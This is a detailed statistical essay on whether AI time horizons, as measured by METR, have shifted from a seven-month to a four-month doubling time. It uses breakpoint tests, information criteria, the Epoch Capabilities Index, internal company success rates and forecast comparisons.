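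Reliability on everyday work may still be improving more slowly than either line. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with the 80% horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. The extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times longer. A constant ratio would leave the doubling time unchanged, but Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolation between June and October 2026. Four months is too short to establish a different rate, and the comparison uses projected METR horizons instead of measured ones.

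## Whether the faster trend can be told from noise

Time horizons never fall exactly on a line, because METR measures each one with some error and some releases are stronger than others. The faster trend would be noise if time horizons have followed one exponential since 2019 and the recent models are above it only because of this scatter. Statisticians reject such an explanation when it would produce results like the observed ones less than one time in 20.

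The calculations below use METR's results on the original tasks for 15 record-holding models, from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, leaving out GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. A single line fitted to the 15 gives a doubling time of 196 days, the same as METR's figure for all 17. The models' time horizons typically differ from this line by about half a doubling, or a factor of 1.45.

The order of the models' deviations from the line gives more reason to doubt a constant trend than their size does. GPT-2 and the first GPT-4 are above the line, the next seven models are all below it, and the last six are all above it. A random ordering of eight models above the line and seven below would form three or fewer consecutive blocks about once in 430 tries. A trend that steepened would produce this pattern.

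### What METR's intervals cover

METR's bootstrap resamples tasks and runs but keeps the list of models fixed. Its intervals therefore don't account for chance in which models developers released, or for how far those models scatter around the trend.

Some of the measurement error doesn't affect the slope of METR's fitted line, because all the models share it. Kwa and colleagues found that the models tend to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73. In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) says that this makes comparisons between models somewhat more precise than the interval for any one model suggests.

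However, the error cancels fully only if all the models share it equally. For models since 2023, METR's doubling-time interval of 129 to 211 days on the old tasks equals about ±0.55 doublings a year. If each model's error were independent and as large as its published interval implies, the slope would be uncertain by only about ±0.4 doublings a year. The real errors therefore seem to make the slope less certain than independent errors would, probably because models of similar ability depend on the same tasks. A few unusually easy long tasks would raise the measured horizons of all the 2025 models but not GPT-4's, which would make the trend steeper.

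### Why a year of data says so little

Ordinary regression gives a different kind of interval, based on how far the points scatter around the line:

standard error of the slope = σ / √S

σ is the typical distance of a model from the line, in doublings. S is again the sum of the squared distances of the release dates from their average. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the slope, or more with very few models.

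For n models released at equal intervals of d years, S = d² × n(n² − 1) / 12. If developers produce m record-holders a year for T years, this is close to mT³/12, so:

variance of the slope ≈ 12σ² / (mT³)

The variance of the estimated slope is inversely proportional to the cube of the period's length. One factor of length comes from the longer period containing more models, and the other two come from the models being spread further from the average date. Doubling the period therefore divides the standard error by 2.8, compared with 1.4 for doubling the number of releases within the same period.

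The next table assumes a true doubling time of four months, five record-holders a year (about the average since GPT-4) and a scatter of half a doubling.

| Period | Models | Standard error (doublings a year) | Typical 95% interval for the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 5 | 0.79 | 2.2 to 25 months |
| Two years | 10 | 0.28 | 3.3 to 5.1 months |
| Three years | 15 | 0.15 | 3.6 to 4.5 months |

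One year of data can't distinguish a doubling time of four months from one of seven months, or even one of two years. Two years of data are enough if the scatter is no larger than it is here.

On METR's old tasks, the regression intervals are:

- 178 to 217 days for the 15 models since 2019, around an estimate of 196.
- 143 to 197 days for the 14 models since 2023, around an estimate of 165.
- 117 to 150 days for the 12 models since 2024, around an estimate of 131.

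Seven months is 213 days, which is inside the first interval and outside the other two. But these intervals leave out errors that the models share, and METR's leave out scatter. Combining both sources of uncertainty for the models since 2023 gives an interval of roughly 128 to 234 days. This interval is somewhat too wide, because it counts part of the measurement error twice, but it includes 213 days, so the old tasks alone don't rule out a seven-month doubling time since 2023.

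*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) fits a regression line to the 80% horizons of 32 models released between February 2019 and November 2025, including many that never held the record. The resulting doubling time is 6.8 months, with an interval of 6.0 to 7.8. This is a precise estimate of the average over the whole period, but it can't show whether the rate changed during it.

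### Comparing two rates

The regression estimates doublings per year directly, so rates are easier to compare in that unit than in days per doubling. METR's long-run trend is 1.86 doublings a year, with an interval of about 1.64 to 2.25 from the old tasks. Its trend since 2023 on the new tasks is 2.79, with an interval of 2.27 to 3.41. The two intervals nearly overlap.

If the two estimates were independent, the gap of 0.93 doublings a year between them would be strong evidence of a difference. Its standard error would be about 0.33, making the gap 2.8 standard errors wide. Two 95% intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the estimates is statistically significant.

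But the two estimates aren't independent, because 11 of the 14 models in the stitched long-run trend are also in the fit since 2023. If growth did speed up, the recent models have already raised the long-run rate, so comparing the two understates the change. On the other hand, neither interval allows for scatter around the trend, and the estimates come from different task sets, which both weaken the evidence for a speedup. Whether the intervals touch depends on hundredths of a doubling, which is too small a margin to settle the question when the estimates differ in so many other ways.

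It is better to compare the periods before and after a possible change, so that each model's release falls in only one of them. An analyst can do this by fitting a line whose slope can change at one date, the breakpoint. With the breakpoint at the release of o1-preview in September 2024, the fit to the 15 models on the old tasks gives 1.67 doublings a year before it and 2.82 after. These are doubling times of 218 and 130 days, close to the seven months and four months in dispute.

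The increase is 1.14 doublings a year, with a regression interval of 0.64 to 1.65. Judging by METR's interval since 2023, the choice of tasks adds a standard error of about 0.28. Including that error widens the interval to roughly 0.4 to 1.9, which still excludes zero.

### Testing for a breakpoint

A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it has an extra slope to adjust. A breakpoint test asks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. For one added slope, the test statistic is:

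F = (E1 − E2) / (E2 / (n − 3))

E1 is the sum of squared errors for the straight line, and E2 is the same sum for the bent line. The bent line has three unknowns (a height and two slopes), so the formula subtracts 3 from the number of models. A large F means the bend removes much more error than an unnecessary parameter would.

For the 15 models and a bend in September 2024, E1 is 3.73 and E2 is 1.23, so F is about 24. If the date is fixed in advance, an F above 4.75 is significant at the 5% level.

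September 2024 is a defensible choice because it comes from a change in how developers trained models. An analyst who instead tries every date and keeps the best one is more likely to find a large F by luck. Ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time. Tests on neighbouring dates use almost the same data, so the true figure is lower, but the threshold for F still has to rise. A cautious rule divides the 5% by the number of dates, which for ten dates means requiring an F of about 11.8.

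*TasteVal* (2026), a study of how well AI systems judge research experiments, uses a more exact method to look for a break in its own measure. It tries a break at every model's release date that leaves at least three models on each side, and fits separate lines before and after. The F statistic, which measures how much better two lines fit than one, was highest at the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, at 26.5. A bootstrap estimated that if there were no break, a search would find an F that large less than once in 1,000 times.

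The same search on the 15 METR models gives these results for breaks from late 2023 to late 2024:

| Model released at the breakpoint | F |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 12 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 26 |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated (October 2024) | 22 |

The largest values are well above even the stricter threshold. But they are so similar in size that the test can't date the change to within several months, or show whether it came before or after the first reasoning model.

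Including the two omitted models, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, could weaken this result. If each were a full doubling away from both the straight and the bent line, F for September 2024 would fall to about 11. That would easily pass the test for a date fixed in advance but fall just short of the stricter threshold for a date found by searching.

When the test uses only the 14 models since 2023, with the bend at GPT-4o, the doubling time is 361 days before the bend and 131 days after it. The 361-day figure depends on only three models and reflects the slow year after GPT-4. This test therefore mostly shows that growth sped up after a lull, which is a weaker claim than that growth became faster than the seven-month trend.

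### If growth itself wanders

All of these tests assume that each model's deviation from the trend line is independent of the last, so one model landing above the line doesn't make the next more likely to be above it. But progress builds on earlier progress. If a developer finds a better training method, later models keep the benefit, and the whole trend moves up from then on.

In the extreme case, growth in each year varies at random around a constant average, and time horizons never return to a fixed line. The variance of the average growth rate then falls only in proportion to the length of the period, instead of its cube:

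variance of the growth rate = v² / T

Here v is how much growth typically varies from year to year, in doublings. Adding more models from the same period hardly helps to tell a faster trend from noise, because the same chance variation in yearly growth affects them all.

The few years of data suggest that v could be large. On the old tasks, the record rose by 0.65 doublings in the year after GPT-4's release and by 2.7 in the year after that. If v is one doubling, the growth from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5 was about 1.9 standard deviations faster than a seven-month trend implies. That is borderline significant even before allowing for GPT-4o being an unusually favourable starting point.

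This is the most plausible way the faster rate could still be noise. But v is little more than a guess, because it comes from the same variable years that might contain a real change.

### Comparing shapes of trend

Even a very large F shows only that a straight line fits badly, not that the trend has a break. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) uses climate data to demonstrate the problem. Tests for a break will eventually reject a straight line if the trend is accelerating smoothly, and over short periods smooth acceleration is hard to tell from a break.

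Analysts therefore also compare several shapes and penalize the more flexible ones. Two common scores are the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria:

AIC = n × ln(E / n) + 2k

BIC = n × ln(E / n) + k × ln(n)

E is the sum of squared misses, n is the number of models, and k is the number of adjustable quantities. Lower scores are better. With 15 models, each extra adjustable quantity adds a penalty of 2 points to AIC and 2.7 to BIC.

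A line with a bend at GPT-4o scores 12 points better on BIC than a straight line, even after penalties for the extra slope and the choice of date. A smooth curve that steepens steadily scores 6 points better than the straight line. The bent line's lead over the curve means little, because the calculation leaves out GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which came between GPT-2 and GPT-4, where the two shapes differ a lot. Informal fits to METR's chart posted online also score best on AIC or BIC with a break in early 2024.

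A third approach scores each shape on how well it predicts held-out data. A shape flexible enough to follow noise will usually predict badly. The published comparisons on METR's data use all of these methods, and their results differ partly because they test different things.

Kwa and colleagues found that an exponential curve fitted their 12 frontier models better than a linear or hyperbolic one. The comparison did not include an exponential whose growth rate changes partway through, so it supports exponential growth but does not show that the rate was constant. They estimated doubling times of 172 days since 2023 and 207 days since 2019, and judged the difference to be within the margin of error.

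Their finding that o3 was above the long-run trend (p = 0.006) adds little evidence of a faster trend, because there is about a 7% chance that at least one of 12 models would look that unusual from noise alone. They recommended a formal test for a change of slope if the faster trend continued, but METR doesn't seem to have published one since.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that growth was slowing. They fitted an S-shaped curve to 15 frontier models released up to 19 November 2025 and found that growth was steepest on 6 June 2025. The average squared error was 27 for the S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential.

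These errors are measured in minutes, not doublings, so a ten-minute miss counts the same for every model, though it is about 6% of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon and 300 times GPT-2's. The early models therefore have almost no effect on the fit. METR also fitted its exponential to logarithms, so that curve was never meant to minimize errors in minutes. Ge and colleagues say that the two errors are not directly comparable and that continued exponential growth is still plausible.

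They also tried a model that multiplies a base ability by a reasoning ability, each of which follows an S-curve. In this model, the base ability passed its steepest point in November 2024, and the reasoning ability would do so in June 2026. New breakthroughs could keep the overall trend rising, but without them it would level off.

New models soon exceeded the ceiling of the simple S-curve. A curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the steepest point, which here was June 2025, when the record was about 100 minutes. The ceiling was therefore around 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the fit, had a time horizon of 289 minutes. Even the lower end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is above 300 minutes.

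*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimated the trend and the difficulty of each task together, using individual task results on TH1.1 for models up to GPT-5.2. An exponential trend gave a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1). The exponential, two shapes that can accelerate and one that levels off differed by at most about six points in their scores for predicting held-out results. Adding the models from before 2023 reduced the gap to about three points, although a single smooth trend then fit poorly around a visible kink.

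One of the accelerating curves, a power law, can also describe slower-than-exponential growth, but the fit gave no support for that. The author also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The data barely changed the range assumed for that date, so they contain almost no information about it.

That analysis did not fit a line with two slopes because of the computing time, but Korenblit fitted one in a reply. The slope changed in early 2024, becoming more than seven times as steep. In a comparison based on predictive performance, the two-slope line received 64% of the weight and the straight line 36%, which Korenblit called "a lean, not a clear win". The size of the change is consistent with the lull after GPT-4, since the original analysis started with the models on TH1.1.

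Epoch AI ran the most demanding comparison in April 2026, testing eight trend shapes on METR's TH1.1 results from 2023 onwards. It fitted each shape to the models released up to a certain date, predicted the results of later models, then added one more model and repeated the process. This tests forecasting directly, because any bend in the trend is fitted without data from later models. The main score was the prediction error over the following six months.

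Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best overall across METR's data and two other measures. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Epoch AI checked the ranking by removing observations and seeing whether the winner changed, but describes this check as approximate and not a formal statistical test. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so the comparison couldn't determine the current growth rate.

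The evidence against a single straight line is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular alternative. The post that could not distinguish between the four shapes used data starting with GPT-4, so it had little earlier data for comparison. Epoch AI's data also started with GPT-4, but its test gave better scores to shapes that predicted the growth in 2025.

### What the 2026 models added

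In early 2026, Cotra still considered it ambiguous whether the recent doubling time was faster than the long-run trend. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, then allowed a test of the 15-model fits, none of which had included it. For its release date, the straight line predicts a time horizon of 3.3 hours, and the line with a bend in September 2024 predicts 5.8 hours. METR measured 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

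The straight line's prediction is below the whole interval, while the bent line's is just inside it. The comparison is imperfect because the predictions are based on the old tasks, and METR tested Opus 4.6 on the new ones, where several recent models had scored higher. A rise as large as GPT-5's 55% would bring the straight line's prediction to 5.1 hours, just below the interval.

The result also makes wandering growth a less convincing explanation. If v is one doubling, growth from GPT-4o to Opus 4.6 on the new tasks was about 3.2 standard deviations above the seven-month trend. Replacing GPT-4o's new result of 5 minutes with its old result of 9.2 minutes reduces the gap to 2.5 standard deviations.

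METR added GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart that spring, but they added less information than you would expect from their number, because the task set could no longer measure the strongest models well. A point with twice the measurement error should have only a quarter of the weight in a fit. Ordinary least squares ignores measurement error and gives the newest, least certain points a lot of influence over the slope. The longer tasks in TH2 reduced this problem, and METR's interval around its estimate of 3.6 months excludes seven months. However, this interval too may leave out scatter between models.

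### How much data would be enough

The formulas can also be used to calculate how long a four-month doubling trend must continue before an analyst can expect to distinguish it from a seven-month one. The two rates are 3 and 1.71 doublings a year, a difference of 1.29. The table shows how much data is needed for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, assuming that there are five evenly spaced record-holders a year and that the seven-month rate is known.

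| Kind of noise | Record-holders needed | Period needed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent scatter of a quarter of a doubling | 6 | 14 months |
| Independent scatter of half a doubling | 9 | 22 months |
| The same, but with a break chosen from ten dates | 11 | 26 months |
| Independent scatter of one doubling | 13 | 31 months |
| Growth that varies by one doubling from year to year | more models hardly help | 4.7 years |

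The 12 record-holders from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5 covered only 18 months, but many of them came out near the start or end of that period, so they give a slope as precise as nine or ten evenly spaced models would over about two years. They also scatter around their trend line by only about a quarter of a doubling. If each model's deviation from the line is independent of the others', the record was already long enough by November 2025 to distinguish a doubling time of four months from one of seven.

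If growth wanders as much as in the last row, a four-month trend that began with GPT-4o would have to continue until early 2029 to reach the same standard. A larger change would be detectable sooner, as Opus 4.6 illustrates. METR can't shorten the wait much by testing more models from the same years. It will also need tasks long enough to measure the models released in the meantime.

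## Whether other measures show the same acceleration

All of METR's time horizons come from its own tasks, so a fault in those tasks could still explain part of the faster trend. Possible examples are GPT-4's low score on TH1.1 and the flat stretch between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A measure that uses different tests would not have those particular faults, and the best-known one also speeds up in 2024.

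### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). By the spring of 2026 it drew on 37 benchmarks, according to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. Few models have taken all of them, so the index estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together:

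expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. Enough models have taken overlapping sets of benchmarks for a computer to find the values that best fit all the scores. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Linear growth in this index corresponds roughly to exponential growth in time horizon. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the index rose by about 24 points while the time horizon on TH1.1 doubled about six times, or about once every four points.

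To look for a change of slope, Epoch AI took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a record. It fitted two joined lines, tried 5,000 dates for the join, and chose the date that gave the smallest errors, 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it.

Randomly resampling the data gave a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the two slopes. The bent line scored better than a straight one by 5.2 points on AIC and 3.4 on BIC, which both penalize extra parameters, and it scored better on BIC in about 80% of the resampled datasets. This is decent evidence, but weaker than METR's data provide, since the bent line's BIC advantage on the old METR tasks is 12 points. Epoch AI also did not test the bent line against a smoothly accelerating curve.

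In a later analysis using data from September 2026, Epoch AI separated the models by type instead of searching for a date when progress accelerated. The record score rose by 6 points a year among non-reasoning models and by 14 among reasoning models.

| Data and method | Slower rate | Faster rate | Speed-up | Date of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, best-fitting bend | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year | 1.9 times | April 2024 |
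| ECI, split by type of model | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | 2.3 times | September 2024 |
| METR time horizons, Epoch AI's fit | – | – | 1.4 times | October 2024 |
| METR time horizons, 15 record-holders on TH1 | 1.7 doublings a year | 2.8 doublings a year | 1.7 times | September 2024 (chosen, not found) |

Four points correspond to one doubling, so a gain of 6 points a year implies a doubling time of eight months, and 14 points a year implies about three and a half months. These are close to the two doubling times in dispute. But the conversion relies on METR's time horizons, so only the ratio between the two rates is independent evidence.

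The two measures agree more closely on how much progress sped up than on when. Epoch AI's 90% interval for when the ECI began rising faster runs from March 2023 to August 2024, entirely before the release of o1-preview. But METR's data can't date the change to within several months either, so a six-month gap between the best estimates is not a real conflict.

### Whether the same fault could bend both

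*METR Time Horizons* used the ECI as a sanity check on METR's faster trend. The check is weaker if the same fault could affect both measures, which could happen in two ways.

Benchmark designers choose problems that current models can nearly solve, because a test that every model fails or every model passes is no use for comparing models. The supply of tests thus changes along with the models. The ECI puts all these tests on one scale by assuming that scores on each of them follow the same S-shaped curve, so that a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts as much as a rise from 73% to 88%. The fit can allow for a benchmark whose curve is steeper or shallower overall, but not for one whose curve has a different shape. If middling scores were unusually easy to raise on the benchmarks that mattered in 2024, the index would rise faster even if the models weren't improving any faster. METR's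 flat stretch is a similar problem, and the record time horizon crossed it in the same period.

Like METR's tasks, the ECI leans heavily towards problems that developers have targeted in training, mainly programming and mathematics. A real acceleration limited to such problems would show up in both measures, so their agreement would not show that AI progress had sped up more generally.

Besides METR's time horizons and the ECI, Epoch AI's April 2026 comparison examined an index of mathematics benchmarks, which also sped up, and an index built from WeirdML V2, which did not. In WeirdML V2, a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained models for such restricted conditions. It also notes that the WeirdML results include only about a year of models from before reasoning training, so an acceleration could easily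 go undetected.

The ECI therefore makes it unlikely that the acceleration comes only from METR's task selection or human timings. It provides little evidence about work that is unlike programming and mathematics.

### Doubling times on other kinds of work

In July 2025, METR estimated time horizons on nine benchmarks. Doubling times ranged from 2.5 to 17 months, with a median of about four months. In a year, a time horizon would grow 28-fold at the fastest of these rates and 1.6-fold at the slowest. The median supports a fast recent rate in several areas, but one doubling time per benchmark can't show whether growth on any of them sped up.

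In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested 41 models on tasks further from programming. They took more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of what people do in each occupation, and had experienced workers rate the models' answers from 1 to 9. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least 7, meaning a manager would accept it without edits. The doubling time was 2.7 months, shorter than almost any estimate from METR's tasks.

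That number depends heavily on the shape of the success curve. On METR's tasks, success drops steeply as tasks get longer, but in the workers' ratings, a task ten times as long lowers the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points. When the curve is this flat, a small rise in success greatly increases the task length at which it crosses any given success rate.

Readers can reproduce the effect from the published figures. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, frontier models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from 60% to 70%.

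1. In log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures, this is a rise from 0.41 to 0.85, or 0.44.
2. A tenfold increase in task length lowers the log-odds by 0.27. The improvement is therefore worth 0.44 / 0.27, or about 1.6 tenfold increases in length.
3. That equals 5.4 doublings in 15 months, or one every 2.8 months.

If the curve were as steep as the typical one in METR's original paper, where the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, a tenfold increase in task length would lower the log-odds of success by about 2. The same ten-point gain would then be worth only 0.7 doublings, or one doubling every 20 months. Both figures are valid, but the 2.7 months and METR's 3.6 months aren't comparable measures of progress. In about half of the occupation groups, the slope was indistinguishable from zero, so there is no meaningful time horizon to double.

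The change in success rates is easier to interpret. Mertens and colleagues found that success rates rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year, with the failure rate halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years. They describe this as a rising tide, in which models get somewhat better at tasks of every length, rather than a wave, in which models suddenly become able to do longer tasks. Their data begin in the spring of 2024, around the time of the bend, so the data can't show whether progress was slower before then.

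### A possible second speed-up

Some evidence, mainly from METR's assessment of Anthropic, suggests another acceleration, in late 2025. For the assessment, METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data.

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgment was "around twice", but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. Lorica (*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other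 developers' models.

Anthropic's redactions prevent readers from checking most of METR's case, but they can roughly check the part about the index using Epoch AI's public scores. Anthropic's best score rose from 126.5 with Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to 146.9 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, or 13 points a year. It then rose to 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or 22 points a year, 1.7 times as fast. But the size of the speedup depends heavily on that last model. Ending with Claude Opus 4.8, released 12 days earlier, gives 16 points a year, only 1.3 times the earlier rate.

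This is also consistent with a one-time jump instead of a lasting change of slope. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump with Claude Mythos, but argues that the internal models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a jump with Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits well. Model size could explain a jump. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* notes that Mythos costs about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times larger, and no developer can repeat an increase like that every few months.

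Another objection is that a speed-up at Anthropic does not necessarily mean that the frontier sped up. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running comment thread, nostalgebraist argued after the assessment appeared that the ECI's 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models and that Anthropic's trend did not accelerate then. In this view, Anthropic's slope roughly doubled in late 2025, and the company caught up and took the lead. So each company sped up once, at different times, and the frontier did not speed up twice.

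Epoch AI's September data fit that account. The record score among reasoning models followed a single straight line from September 2024 to June 2026. By mid-August the line had reached 164.5 points, but the record was still Claude Fable 5's 162.5, so the industry-wide frontier was, if anything, slightly behind its trend. The data stop before the strongest models of the autumn.

If the frontier did speed up a second time, a single doubling time fitted to the whole period since 2024 would describe neither the slower part nor the faster one. For example, if time horizons doubled every five months for 18 months and then every 2.5 months for a year, they would double 8.4 times in 30 months. That is an average of once every 3.6 months, which happens to match METR's latest estimate. An analyst who took 3.6 months as the current rate would expect 10-fold growth over the next year, when the recent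 rate implied 28-fold.

The acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining data starts even later. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR note, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's code. OpenAI published the loss as the logarithm of perplexity, which fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 and by 0.156 a year from February 2026, about seven times as fast.

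The loss data show no bend in 2024. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and reinforcement learning is a leading explanation of the 2024 bend in the ECI. The loss data therefore can't confirm that bend, but they don't count against it either.

The 2026 bend may also be specific to OpenAI. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw argued that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. The ECI and METR's own capability index show no matching break. METR's tentative explanation, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how much they gain from producing more text when they answer. If so, a better base model would not necessarily raise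 benchmark scores by a corresponding amount.

### Success in the companies' own work

OpenAI and Google have published figures on how often AI agents succeed at work their employees want done. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that, without help, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, according to the company. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs OpenAI's models.

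Naam argues from these data that METR's chart and the forecasts based on it are badly misleading. In his main comparison, he extrapolates METR's trend through the ECI and gets an 80%-success horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

Naam claims that time horizons on real work are far shorter than METR's chart suggests, and that they are also lengthening more slowly. Only the second claim affects the doubling time, because horizons that were shorter by a constant factor would still double at the same rate.

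The claim about level is well supported, though the largest ratios overstate the gap. When Naam compares estimates for the same models, the gaps shrink to 33 and 41 times, so roughly a factor of four in the larger ratios seems to come from comparing different models. METR's later measurements also suggest the extrapolation is too high. GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks about a working week long. If that means its 50% horizon is 40 hours, and its 80% horizon is between a fifth and an eleventh of that, as for earlier models, its 80% horizon is four to eight hours, which is still 20 to 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

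Naam's essay discusses three replies from critics: that the ECI is a poor basis for the comparison, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies with data, and that some internal tasks are impossible. Impossible tasks could matter a great deal at 80% success. METR removes broken tasks from its set, but an employee may ask for something no one could do, or describe a task too vaguely.

If 10% of internal tasks are impossible, a model must succeed at 89% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall. With a success curve of the typical steepness in METR's original paper, this cuts the 80% horizon by more than half. If 18% are impossible, the model needs almost 98% on the rest, and the 80% horizon becomes about 15 times shorter. Impossible tasks affect the 50% horizon much less. OpenAI's 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours implies an internal 50% horizon of a little under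 three hours, far longer than 12 minutes.

A constant share of impossible tasks would not explain slower growth, as long as the success curve keeps the same steepness. The claim about growth therefore needs separate evidence, and the only evidence for it is the slow growth of OpenAI's internal horizon between June and October 2026. Over four months, a horizon that doubles every four months grows 2-fold, while one that doubles every seven months grows 1.5-fold. Small changes in the mix of tasks could hide that difference. If a tenth of the tasks shifted from checking training runs to complex programming, the overall success rate would drop by more than five percentage points, even with no change in the models.

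OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) describes researchers giving agents increasingly complex tasks, and the agents succeeding more often. As people learn to trust agents, they hand over work they would once have kept for themselves. If that makes tasks of the same length harder on average, the internal horizon will lengthen more slowly than the models improve. METR avoids this problem by giving old and new models the same tasks. To measure growth on real work the same way, the companies would have to rerun a fixed set of past requests on each new model.

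## How each doubling time has fared as a forecast

The doubling times so far come mostly from lines fitted to models that were already out. Forecasting is a harder test because nobody can adjust the line after seeing the results. February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet held the record, is a good starting point. The next month, before any of the later models appeared, METR's first paper gave a doubling time of 212 days since 2019 and a shorter one of 104 days for models released in 2024.

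### Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet

On the TH1.1 tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a time horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 came out nine months later, so the two rates predict:

seven-month doubling: 60 × 2^(9/7) = 146 minutes

four-month doubling: 60 × 2^(9/4) = 285 minutes

METR measured 320 minutes. The table gives the same comparison for four models that set records between February 2025 and February 2026.

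| Model | Seven-month prediction | Four-month prediction | Measured | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | 71 minutes | 80 minutes | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 102 minutes | 153 minutes | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 146 minutes | 285 minutes | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 3.1 hours | 7.2 hours | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

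All four models did better than either rate predicts. So did GPT-5.2, another record-holder, released in December 2025. Its measured time horizon was about 5.9 hours, while the seven-month rate predicted 2.6 hours and the four-month rate 5.2. For every model in the table, the seven-month prediction is below the measured interval and the four-month prediction is inside it. METR's March 2026 correction lowered recent time horizons by up to 20%, but the four-month rate still fits better. Taking the full 20% off Opus 4.5's result leaves 256 minutes, much closer to the four-month prediction of 285 than to the seven-month prediction of 146.

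These forecasts depend heavily on the starting value. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's interval runs from 32 to 106 minutes, and if its true time horizon was 106 minutes, seven-month doubling would give 258 minutes for Opus 4.5. Starting from a different model can also reverse which rate forecasts better. On the old tasks, o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025. From there, the seven-month rate gives 190 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released on 19 November, and the four-month rate gives 323. METR measured 173 minutes, so the seven-month rate was much closer. For Opus 4.5, released five days later, the two rates give 194 and 333 minutes. METR measured 289, so the four-month rate was closer.

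### Starting from the fitted lines

A line fitted to several models depends less on any one of them. The two lines below use only the old tasks and only models released by February 2025. The slow line is fitted to nine record-holders from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, again without GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Its doubling time is 213 days, almost the same as METR's 212. The fast line is fitted to the last six of those models, from GPT-4o onwards, and its doubling time is 122 days, or four months.

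| Model | Slow line (minutes) | Fast line (minutes) | Measured (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 50 | 79 | 94 |
| Grok 4 | 65 | 127 | 109 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 71 | 148 | 114 |
| GPT-5 | 72 | 150 | 138 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 101 | 271 | 173 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 102 | 279 | 289 |

The slow line is too low for all six models, typically by a factor of 1.9. The fast line is too high for four and too low for two, and is typically off by a factor of 1.2.

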